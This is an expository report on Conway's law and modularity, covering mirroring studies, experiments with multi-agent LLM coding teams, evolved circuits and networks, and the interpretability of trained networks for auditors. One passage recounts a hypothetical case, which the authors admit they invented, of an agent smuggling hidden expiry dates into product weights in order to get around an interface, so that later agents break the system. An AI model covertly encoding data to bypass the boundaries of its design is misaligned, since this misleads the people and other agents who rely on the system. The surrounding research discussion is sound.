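*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies from software, cars, aircraft, construction and other industries. Of these, 68 examined whether the ties between people (communication, a shared location or a common employer) matched the dependencies in their work.

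| What the studies examined | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work inside a firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Mirroring held fully in 35 of the 50 studies of firms and failed in four, three of which were about software. In open collaborative projects, most of which also produced software, mirroring failed more often than it held.

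This is consistent with the matched pairs, in which open-source software supplied the supporting evidence, because the two kinds of study tested different things. MacCormack and colleagues compared whole programs and found that looser organizations wrote more modular ones. Most of the open-project studies tested something closer to Conway's claim, whether the people within a project were organized along the same lines as its code, and often they weren't. An open-source program can be modular even if no particular group owns any of its modules.

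Colfer and Baldwin attribute the failures to digital tools that let people coordinate in new ways. In the FreeBSD operating system project, developers on different continents changed the same module on the same day. In some programming contests, entrants could copy and modify each other's code, and one researcher described the winning entry as the "tangled effort of dozens of people". Core developers often worked throughout a program. Contributors making small changes could look at the current code, change it and see what happened, without talking to anyone. Biologists call this kind of coordination *stigmergy*, and ants do something similar when they follow scent trails left by other ants.

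Firms can also avoid mirroring deliberately. When outside developers rejected the code of Netscape's Mozilla browser as too complex, a team inside the company made it more modular without changing what it did. According to Colfer and Baldwin, such teams work against their own organization's tendencies, because people who sit together and talk freely tend to let modules that are separate in theory merge into one interconnected system.

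The remaining 74 studies in the review examined whether mirroring is beneficial. Among the 64 that dealt with firms, mirrored organizations did well in 21 and badly in six, and unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in ten. In 20 studies (the categories overlap), firms kept the work divided but learned more about their neighbours' parts than their own tasks required. The firms did well in all 20, but management researchers like to study successful firms, so these results probably overstate the strategy's benefits.

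The ten failures of unmirrored organizations all happened because the firms had split up the work before they understood how the parts affected each other. Interface specifications can fail even for a simple component. Chrysler gave a supplier explicit specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers, but the supplier misunderstood some of them and the two firms had to start again. The second attempt succeeded after their engineers began phoning each other every day.

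### Which causes which?

The direction of cause is unsettled because a match between team and product can arise in two ways. Conway thought the organization shapes the design. The sociologist James Thompson, writing at about the same time, argued that people whose tasks depend on each other should work in the same group, which means the design shapes the organization. Colfer and Baldwin observe that management scholars tend to treat technical dependencies as fixed and organizations as something to design, while engineers tend to do the reverse. Technical dependencies and organizations can both be changed, though it takes some effort.

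The most consistent group of studies in the review supports Thompson's direction. In all seven studies of whole industries, the industry broke up into specialized firms after its product design became more modular. IBM's System/360, the first modular computer system, had this effect on computer makers. But an industry reorganizes much more slowly than a project team, so Conway's direction could still dominate within a single project.

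A more recent study doesn't settle whether team structure shapes code. *A Quantitative Study on Conway's Law in Technical Architectures* (Grewe, 2025) linked pairs of programmers who had recently changed the same code and compared the resulting network with the structure of the software. In regression models, modular networks were strongly associated with modular software. Architectures also tended to be worse where expertise was concentrated in too few people. But programmers working on different features of an already modular program have less reason to touch the same code, so the network would look modular even if the organization had no effect on the code.

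*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, a Microsoft study, examined faults rather than code structure. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili devised measures of how complex the organization behind each piece of Windows Vista was and used them to predict which program files would be prone to failure. About 86% of the files these measures flagged were failure-prone, and the measures caught 84% of all the failure-prone files. The corresponding figures were 79% and 66% for measures of the code's complexity, and 74% and 70% for measures of the dependencies between files.

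This finding suggests that the history of who worked on a program contains information that standard measurements of the code don't capture. A company that keeps its agents' logs would have an unusually complete history of this kind. The finding doesn't test mirroring, though, because a confused organization could write faulty code with good boundaries between modules.

### One agent or many

Conway's reasoning leads to opposite predictions for AI, depending on how many agents do the work.

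A single agent that holds the whole design doesn't have to negotiate with anyone, so team structure doesn't restrict which parts it connects. It can use a detail of one part while writing another, as the developers in a shared office did, but without having to go and ask a colleague. The design can therefore become tangled, though the agent may still build modules for other reasons, such as a limited context window.

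Agents with separate contexts should face sharper boundaries than people do. Colleagues pick up a lot from lunch conversations and old projects. An agent has only its training, its instructions and what it looks up. If nobody tells it how another agent stores customer records, and it doesn't check, it has to guess. On this reasoning, a large team of agents should produce either clean modules with written interfaces or parts that don't fit together.

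The second prediction is less certain than it seems. Agents usually share a code repository, and they can coordinate through it as open-source contributors do. Copies of one model may also make the same assumptions. Two copies might store records in the same format without communicating, and their parts would then fit together for a reason that appears in no specification or message log. A later agent running on a different model could break the connection without detecting it.

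Teams of agents are also easier to rearrange. Conway wrote that the less flexible an organization's communication structure is, the more its designs copy that structure, and that large organizations are the least flexible. A company can't reorganize 500 engineers for each task, but it can reorganize 500 agents. If it arranges them to fit the design each time, any mirroring would run in Thompson's direction, from the design to the team. But agents are also easy to add, so managers may be more tempted than Conway's were to put too many on a job before anyone understands it.

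### When two agents write one class

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write code together without communicating. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python *class*, a unit of code that bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. The two agents wrote alternate methods of the same class, and a program joined the results. One agent had instructions to always store data as lists, and the other to always use dictionaries, which look items up by name. Neither saw the class's constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. For comparison, a single agent with no such instructions wrote the whole class and did see the constructor.

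Chacón Sartori repeated this with four levels of specification. The most detailed level described each method in detail, named the data structures and gave worked examples. The least detailed gave only each method's name, inputs and outputs. The score was the average share of tests that the finished class passed. The main run used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Specification | One agent | Two agents | Gap in percentage points |
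|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Full, without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Simplified, data structures not named | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Names, inputs and outputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

More detail helped both arrangements, but the gap between them stayed at around 30 points. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap averaged about 32 points. The single agent had an unfair advantage because it could see the constructor, so a follow-up on 50 tasks varied who could see it separately from how the work was divided. Splitting the work lowered scores by 16 to 20 points, and hiding the constructor lowered them by a further 11 to 15.

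Chacón Sartori concludes that the penalty comes from working independently, not from the opposing instructions, because it persisted when both agents saw the same constructor. That doesn't follow, because the agents still had the opposing instructions in that condition. None of the four conditions in the follow-up paired two agents who were free to choose the same format. Two copies of one model without those instructions might do much better.

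The experiment also divided the work in about the worst possible way, by giving alternate methods of a class to different agents. The methods of a class share its data, so a class is the sort of unit that programmers should keep together under the principle of information hiding. The experiment shows that splitting a module between agents works badly, which is a reason to divide work at the module boundaries. It is weaker evidence about how well the work goes when different agents get whole modules.

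In another part of the study, a third agent tried to combine the two incompatible halves that the first two had written from the barest specification. When the third agent had only that specification, the merged classes passed 52.7% of the tests, and adding an automatic report of the conflicts between the halves made no difference. When it had the full specification and no report, they passed 88.9%, about the same as the 88.3% for a single agent working alone. Most likely, the third agent largely redesigned the class as one piece, which fixed the incompatibilities by undoing the division of labour.

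The conflict detector caught about 63% of the failed combinations. Many of the rest had no visible mismatch in structure. For instance, two agents could both use dictionaries but name the entries differently.

### Assigned roles and chosen ones

Many published agent teams divide work by job title. MetaGPT has product manager, architect, engineer and tester agents that pass each other standard documents, according to *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). ChatDev, a similar system, takes its agents through the stages of a traditional software project. MapCoder gives retrieval, planning, coding and debugging to different agents, and its debugging agent contributed the most to its accuracy.

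These teams divide a project by stage, while Conway's argument is about teams that divide it by part. If one engineer agent writes all the code, there is no division between authors for the code to reflect, however many managers and testers the team has. The team's structure would appear in the plans and test reports instead.

Some frameworks also limit which messages each agent receives. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025) describes agents that publish messages and subscribe only to those relevant to their role, which reduces communication. However, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that teams that coordinate through language often run into conflicts when several agents change one codebase at the same time.

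In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) asked whether agents do better when they choose their own roles. The study covered more than 25,000 runs with eight models and teams of four to 256 agents. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned every other agent a role, and they all worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked one after another in a fixed order, and each saw the finished output of everyone before it and decided what, if anything, to contribute. In two others, agents chose their roles at the same time, either after announcing their intentions or with only a record of past roles to guide them.

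A separate model graded the answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1. In a pilot with eight agents, sequential teams scored 0.724 and coordinated teams 0.640, while the two kinds that chose roles simultaneously scored 0.510 and 0.503. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sequential teams scored 0.875 and coordinated teams 0.767. Sequential teams had an advantage of about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

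Dochkina takes this as evidence for self-organization, but unlike the coordinated agents, the sequential agents could read other agents' finished work as well as choose their own roles. A more direct comparison of free and fixed roles gave much weaker results. Free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Since GLM-5 still gained 12% from the sequential arrangement, reading finished work probably mattered more than choosing a role.

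The tasks were planning and business problems, such as a security review or a dispute over resources between a chief executive and the legal department, so the scores don't carry over directly to code. The teams' behaviour may be more informative. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles across the runs, and in teams of 256 about 45% of the agents chose to sit out. An organization that changes this much from task to task has no stable structure for the code of a long-lived program to reflect.

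### Should agent teams copy human ones?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, argue that AI agents shouldn't divide up work the way human teams do. In their view, modules, information hiding and the division of labour exist mainly because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A language model can take in far more than that but keeps no lasting memory, so hiding parts of a program from it removes information it could have used and can't recall from experience. Giving agents job titles makes this worse, because each agent has to summarise what it knows in a few paragraphs of English for the next.

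Wang and colleagues describe a food-stock system whose interface hides expiry dates. An agent that needs the date encodes it in the last decimal places of a product's weight, changing 1.25 kg to 1.250001719842 kg. Later, another agent cuts off the extra decimals to save memory, and the shop starts selling fresh stock at a 99% discount. In another example, an agent playing a product manager invents a feature from a vague request. The developer agent builds it well and the tester agent approves it, because none of them remembers enough of the project to object. These failures are plausible, but Wang and colleagues made them up to illustrate the argument and don't show how often similar failures happen.

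They propose a flat repository that every agent can see in full, with automatic signals instead of fixed boundaries. Each module would have a risk score that rises with the number of modules that depend on it and with how often it has changed. The score would steer agents away from risky edits. Marks on temporary fixes would fade once the fixes were no longer needed. Another signal would stop agents from combining code with incompatible purposes.

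Part of this argument has experimental support, since hiding the constructor made Chacón Sartori's agents perform worse. But those agents did best with a detailed written specification, and an agent that starts each day with no memory has more reason to want such specifications, because it can reread a short interface more easily than a whole repository. Wang and colleagues also concede that boundaries control dependencies, support verification and make it clear who is accountable. They would keep human-style structures where people interact with the system and drop them inside it, so the structure people see would differ from that of the working code.

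*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison et al., 2025) takes the more moderate position that organization science can help engineers build reliable agent teams if the engineers adapt it to how agents fail, for example by drifting out of their roles in long conversations. Its medical example compares a team divided by speciality, like the departments of a hospital, with a team divided by steps in a standard procedure. Dividing by speciality makes it easier to bring in the right expert, while dividing by steps makes the process predictable, so engineers can debug it one step at a time and check that it complies with the rules. Some human structures may therefore be worth copying because they help people inspect the work, even if the agents could work without them.

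### Nobody seems to have measured it yet

A limited search found no study that measures mirroring in agent-built code by comparing a program's structure with that of the agent team that wrote it. Chacón Sartori cites Conway's law but measures how many tests the code passes, and two agents can write a tangled program that passes every test. The closest match is *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which compares the complexity of code from different arrangements of agents. It uses HumanEval, a set of problems that each require a single function, so the code has hardly any boundaries between parts for a team to shape.

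The experiment would be easier to run on agents than on people. MacCormack and colleagues had to search for existing pairs of products because they couldn't assign programmers to organizations at random. A researcher with agents could give the same model the same large project many times, sometimes to a single agent, sometimes to ten agents that can read everything, and sometimes to ten that see only their own part and a written interface. The logs would record every message and every file each agent opened. If Conway was right that a team's structure shapes its code, rather than the reverse, the third arrangement should produce programs with the lowest propagation cost, at least among those that work.

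## What does optimization build when nobody asks for modules?

Conway's law applies only where a design can copy the structure of an organization. An automated search has no organization, so any modules it produces must have a cause other than designers' memory or communication. Since the 1990s, researchers have run such searches on circuits, small neural networks and programs. Most of the designs were not modular when only performance counted, but several searches produced modules when something else counted too.

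### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary search to configure a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's cells, without a clock or outside components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

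Each candidate circuit was described by a string of 1,800 bits. The search began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, tested the circuit with ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The next generation kept the best string unchanged, and its other 49 strings came from recombining and mutating the high scorers. By about generation 4,100, the output had no visible flaws.

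Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output and found that about half the cells weren't on one. Next, a program froze randomly chosen cells at a constant value and left them frozen if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells, including some with no path to the output. Freezing one of these severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suspected an interaction through the power supply or an electromagnetic effect, but didn't identify the mechanism.

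So the wiring diagram left out some of the coupling, and a propagation cost calculated from it would have missed those cells' influence. The freezing test wasn't fully reliable either. In one corner of the circuit, freezing a single cell changed the score too little for the program to detect, but freezing several together had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch this. An auditor who disables one part at a time could likewise overlook parts that matter in any system where many small influences add up.

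Thompson wrote that human engineers have to divide a circuit into parts because nobody could design on paper with the equations for every piece of metal and silicon. The search didn't need these divisions because it only measured what the chip did. Thompson found the circuit's lack of modularity "unsurprising", since the way the bits encoded a circuit did not favour modules.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the 10°C range that occurred during the run and began to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations restored perfect performance. To fix this, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would change the objective without further constraining the search. The experiment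 proves that a search can produce a circuit like this. But it was a single run on a small task, with no comparison run that favoured modules, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

### Goals that change in parts

In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small networks towards goals that kept changing. One goal might be to compute "(X or Y but not both) *and* (Z or W but not both)". Some generations later the *and* became an *or*, and later it changed back, while the two halves of the problem stayed the same. Under these conditions the networks developed a module for each half, and after each change they quickly rewired the connections between modules.

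When the goal stays constant, such simulations usually produce non-modular networks. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) adds that even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular, much as Flint expected of programs.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to convey the idea:

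y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂
y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂

This network is modular if b and c are zero, because each output then depends only on its own input. Suppose the goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). Any weights with a + b = 1 and c + d = 1 work, so a search might stop at a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. If the goal then changes to turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), the weights must satisfy a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. The shortest route from the old weights leads to a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 1. The network has separated into two parts, and since these weights also meet the first goal, switching back to it won't change them.

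Changing the goal produces modules only if the old and new goals share sub-problems. If the second goal were to turn (1, −1) into (3, 0), the search would settle at a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0.5, which isn't modular because each output depends on both inputs.

Parter and colleagues looked for the same effect in nature and found that the metabolic networks of bacteria tend to be more modular where environments change more often. It is unclear how many natural environments change in the right way, or often enough, to produce this effect. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, describe a route to modularity that doesn't require a changing environment. When one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity in some cells while preserving an old pattern in others, modules keep the two patterns from interfering.

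### A price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. In animal brains, nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and signals take time to travel along them. Neuroscientists had long suspected that these demands might make brains modular, but nobody had tested the idea in simulated evolution.

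The task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as an object, and the network had to answer whether both sides contained one. A human engineer would probably check each side separately and then combine the answers. But the score depended only on the network's final answers to all 256 possible patterns. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks over 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition. In one condition, selection considered performance alone. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Connection cost counted in only a quarter of the comparisons, to keep performance the main criterion.

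| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with nodes that solved each side's sub-problem perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

A performance of 0.98 means about five wrong answers out of 256. The extra constraint improved performance. Networks with less wiring have fewer connections to adjust, and a mutation in one module does less damage elsewhere. The result concerns what a search finds in a limited time. When Clune and colleagues mapped the possible designs, they found perfect networks at both high and low modularity. Selection on performance alone therefore did not favor modular perfect networks over tangled ones. Less wiring went with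 higher modularity only among the perfect networks that used the least wiring.

Clune and colleagues tested whether the layout of the inputs alone might have produced a left module and a right module, since the penalty was on connection length and the left-hand pixels sit next to each other. When they shuffled the input positions at the start of each run, the median Q was still 0.35 and the median performance still 1.0, neither significantly different from the results with the normal layout. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also produced modules. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not, so the modules came from selection for networks with fewer or shorter connections and not simply from frequent deletion.

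Two other results are less encouraging for an auditor. In 44% of the runs with a connection cost, the best division of the network into two modules didn't separate left from right. And when the task was to detect whether any four pixels were on, which has no natural parts, the connection cost still made networks more modular than selection on performance alone. Modules can result from the connection cost as well as from the structure of the problem, so an auditor who finds a module can't assume it has a nameable function. The networks were also tiny, with at most 15 nodes besides the inputs.

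Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, asked whether the same penalty on connections would also produce *hierarchy*, meaning modules built from smaller modules. Their main task was a three-stage logic problem in which each stage combined the previous stage's results in pairs. Without the penalty, networks tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer, whereas with it they solved the small sub-problems first and combined the answers step by step. Final performance was similar, but the networks with the penalty reached a solution sooner.

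Mengistu and colleagues also tested networks under a condition that penalized connections but selected *against* modularity. These networks had a Q as low as that of networks selected on performance alone, yet they were more hierarchical, solved more of the sub-problems and adapted faster. A low Q is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks intelligible internal steps. Mengistu and colleagues caution that having few connections might by itself explain some or all of the faster adaptation.

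Some tasks seem to limit connections even when selection doesn't explicitly penalize them. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved networks to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for accurate forecasts alone reduced connection cost, and the networks settled in a narrow band of intermediate modularity. In the retina task, by contrast, networks with high connection cost and little modularity could also perform perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, may behave more like selection on performance alone did in the retina task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that gradient descent tends not to find modular solutions, even to modular tasks, unless training encourages them, for example with a penalty modelled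 on noise in the brain.

### Programs that keep growing

Genetic programming applies evolutionary search to computer programs. In the early 1990s, its users noticed that after some generations the programs often began to grow rapidly without getting better at their task. They called this *bloat*.

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, studied the growth of programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness and found that selection caused the growth. They argue that once improvements become rare, the search mostly finds programs that score the same as existing ones. For any given behaviour, there are many more long programs than short ones. A program can compute x + 1 as x + 1 + 0, as (x + 1) × 1, or in endless longer ways. A search that treats equal scores as equally good will therefore drift towards long programs.

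The simplest remedy is to charge for length:

adjusted score = original score − c × length

If c is 0.01, an extra 50 instructions must raise the original score by more than half a point to be worth keeping. This discourages padding, but a short program can still be tangled.

John Koza's remedy was to let the search write its own subroutines, which he called *automatically defined functions*. A program then has a main part and one or more subroutines, and evolution can change them all. If a subroutine squares its input, for example, the main part can compute x⁸ by applying it three times in a row, so the search doesn't have to evolve the same multiplication in three places. In *The role of Hierarchies and Reuse in Genetic Programming*, Koza reports that on a variety of problems subroutines reduced both the search effort and the size of the solutions, provided the problem's difficulty was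 above some break-even point. In the three problems he tested at several sizes, these reductions grew as the problem grew.

Koza also let the search choose how many subroutines a program had. One operation copies a subroutine and divides the existing calls between the original and the copy. The program still does what it did before, but later mutations can specialize the two versions. Koza compares this to gene duplication.

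These modules helped the search, but they didn't necessarily make the programs easier for people to read. According to Koza, the subroutines exploited regularities in the problem in ways very unlike a human programmer's. Evolved subroutines are often complicated, and some do nothing useful, such as those that the main program never calls or that just give a variable a new name.

Systems in which a language model edits the code can also produce needless complexity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using one such system, AlphaEvolve, to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. An early program consisted of one known type of probe followed by a simple linear step. The final program had complicated gating and regularization, but on test metrics it beat the starting program by less than expected from its score during the search.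 The paper recommends tracking measures that the search isn't optimizing.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found a different kind of waste. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run, and this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. This repetition during the search doesn't necessarily make the final program longer.

### From pipelines to end-to-end learning

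Engineers sometimes remove the boundaries between modules so that optimization can work across them. Traditional self-driving software, for example, is a pipeline in which one module finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, another predicts their movements, a third plans a path and a fourth controls the wheel and pedals. *End-to-end learning* instead trains one system to turn camera images into driving commands. Engineers at Nvidia did this for steering in 2016. They argued that people choose intermediate steps such as lane detection partly because those steps are easy to interpret, and that this doesn't guarantee the best driving.

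In a self-driving pipeline, the perception module might train on how accurately it locates objects. That training penalises a one-metre error about a parked car 80 metres away as much as a one-metre error about a child at the kerb. If the whole system trains on the quality of the driving instead, the error signal passes back through the planner into the perception module, which learns to be accurate about the objects that matter to the driving. But its output no longer has to be a list of object positions. The two modules may end up exchanging other numbers that work better but that an engineer cannot interpret.

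Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, argued in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, that training can merge separate modules into a better whole. In ordinary software, modules communicate through fixed interfaces, and improving one doesn't automatically adapt the others. But developers can take separately trained neural networks that have to work together and train them further as one system. Karpathy acknowledged that people might then have to choose between a model they understand that is 90% accurate and one they don't that is 99% accurate.

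Tesla later moved its driving software this way. The release notes for version 12, in early 2024, described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a mixed design in late 2025. The parts of its model exchange learned signals and can train together, but the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads that other software can use for checks. Waymo's design suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of joint training while keeping some readable interfaces, although maintaining them takes extra work.

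### Radio chips that nobody can explain

In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton used AI to design the metal structures that carry and shape signals in high-frequency radio chips. Engineers usually assemble these structures from familiar shapes whose behaviour they can calculate. The team divided the area into a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. A neural network trained on simulations predicted how each pattern would behave, quickly enough for the team to search huge numbers of patterns. The resulting layouts look almost random. Sengupta said people can't really understand them, though they can work better than conventional designs.

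This resembles Thompson's circuit, but with an important difference for auditors. People fixed the points where signals enter and leave each structure and specified what should happen between them. The inside is integral but the interface is ordinary, so engineers can simulate, build and measure the structure without knowing why the pattern works. Such testing is much easier for a passive piece of metal, whose response they can measure across its whole frequency range, than for a system with a practically unlimited number of possible inputs.

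### Would self-optimizing AI defeat interpretability?

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, predicted in 2021 that optimization would eventually take over the design of AI's own architecture. In Cannell's reading of the history, researchers keep adding hand-designed machinery to their systems until a simpler, more general method replaces it and leaves more of the design to optimization. The next step would be systems that continually redesign their own architectures and learning algorithms. Cannell argued that interpretability would then fail because the effort needed to understand such systems would grow faster than people's willingness to make it. Fixed networks are already hard to analyse, and these systems would also keep changing while researchers studied them.

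Quintin Pope replied that self-optimizing systems might be easier to interpret than current ones. The brain has regions that specialize in vision, hearing and other functions, and Pope expected self-organizing systems to develop specialized parts too. Different parts of a network also have to be able to use each other's signals, which favours consistent internal representations. Pope also doubted that architectures would change so fast, since brains have much the same layout across many species.

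Cannell agreed that specialization probably makes the brain easier to interpret, but attributed that specialization to the need to keep wiring short. Artificial networks run as simulations on ordinary computers, where a connection between distant neurons needn't use more resources than one between neighbours. Brain-like hardware, or stronger pressure to use few connections, could change this. Cannell also said the prediction was meant to explore something of a worst case.

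The experiments that penalized connections support both sides of this exchange. Selection on performance alone produced tangled networks, as Cannell predicted, while adding even a small penalty for connections usually produced modular ones. The penalty didn't have to depend on distance, so AI systems might develop specialized parts without brain-like hardware. But the retina results also support Cannell's further point that the most efficient number of connections is unlikely to be the best number for human understanding.

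### Which costs does AI development impose?

Whether optimization produces modules therefore depends on the objective and on what counts against a design. For trained weights, the main objective is to predict or act well, and very little counts against extra connections. Standard AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so a weight of zero usually takes as much time as any other. Many developers penalize large weights, typically by the sum of their squares, but this penalty is not a fixed amount per connection and can even favour extra ones. If two neurons carry the same signal, relying on one with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while relying on both with weights of 0.5 gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

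Speed and expense are larger concerns at the level of the architecture. Moving data between chips is slow, so designers of large models try to limit how much data passes between parts that run on different chips. Computation is expensive, so many models send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. An AI that designs architectures will face the same constraints and has reason to keep such divisions. But these divisions exist to save time and money, and like the modules that formed on the retina task without natural parts, they needn't match any division of the problem that a person would recognize.

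The pressures towards modules are strongest in the surrounding software, where every line an agent reads uses compute and every test takes time to run. Requirements also tend to change in some parts and not others, much like the goals in Kashtan and Alon's work. For example, a company may replace its payment provider but keep the rest of its shop. These pressures apply only if somebody will have to change the program later. When an agent writes a script for one use, or can easily rewrite a whole program instead of editing it, its situation is closer to a search with a fixed goal.

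## Are trained neural networks modular inside?

Training sets the weights of a neural network, even when people design everything else about it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". An AI that designs other AI systems therefore has no human arrangement of the weights to disrupt, but it could reduce whatever order training produces, so it matters how much order today's networks have.

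### Grouping neurons by their connections

One way to look for modules is to treat the network as a graph. In early work on small networks and image classifiers, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, drew each neuron as a point and each connection as a line, weighted by its strength. A program then divided the neurons into 12 groups, keeping as much of the weight as possible inside groups. The score for a division is its *n-cut*:

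n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of lines leaving group i) / (weight of all line ends in group i)

A network divided into twelve equal groups of neurons would score 0 if the groups were isolated from each other and about 11 if they were connected at random, because eleven-twelfths of each group's connection weight would then go to other groups. Filan and colleagues' small networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and training usually lowered the score.

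A score, like Q, means little without a comparison, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed. One mid-sized image network was no more clusterable after training than before, unless the researchers also pruned its weakest connections. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

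Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the neurons of three Qwen2.5 language models by their activity, together with the inputs that activated them. The modules corresponded to recognizable topics. But the method puts every neuron in exactly one module and favours modules of similar size, so it would produce separate modules even in a network whose functions overlapped heavily.

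### Isolating one job at a time

A group of well-connected neurons may not perform any particular subtask. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead chose a subtask and looked for the weights it needs. They froze a trained network's weights, then trained a *mask* that switched off as many of them as possible while the network could still do the subtask. The weights left on are the module for that subtask, if it has one.

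When a network had learned both to add and to multiply, the masks for the two operations differed most in the middle layers, and multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the network had specialized to some extent. In another experiment, networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. They learned addition twice, in mostly different weights, whereas a programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. In one type of network, deleting every weight needed for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%.

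Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks specialize but don't reuse their modules. Auditing such a network is like auditing a program full of copied and pasted code. If an auditor proves that the module for one sum is correct, they still have to check the module that computes the other.

These networks were tiny, but a recent experiment on language models also found separate modules for some jobs and not others. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, studied 939,008 neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They measured how each neuron's activity was divided among four academic subjects, and separately among English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. A neuron equally active for all four categories would have a 25% share for each. They then switched off the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one category and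 measured how much more damage this did than switching off the same number at random.

| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with over 60% of their activity in one category | none | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the target category, relative to the others | at most 2.4 times | at least 37 times |

Removing the largest model's Chinese neurons made the probability it gave to the correct next piece of Chinese text more than 5,000 times lower on average, but barely affected its English. There was no comparable group of neurons to remove for subjects such as biology. Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's internal activity more than 85% of the time. An overseer could therefore detect that a model is working on biology but couldn't remove its knowledge of biology by deleting neurons, at least not neurons chosen this way.

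Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English use different characters and words, so training on each language adjusts different weights, while biology and physics questions are both in English, so training on them adjusts largely the same ones. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only two ways of dividing up the data and no large models.

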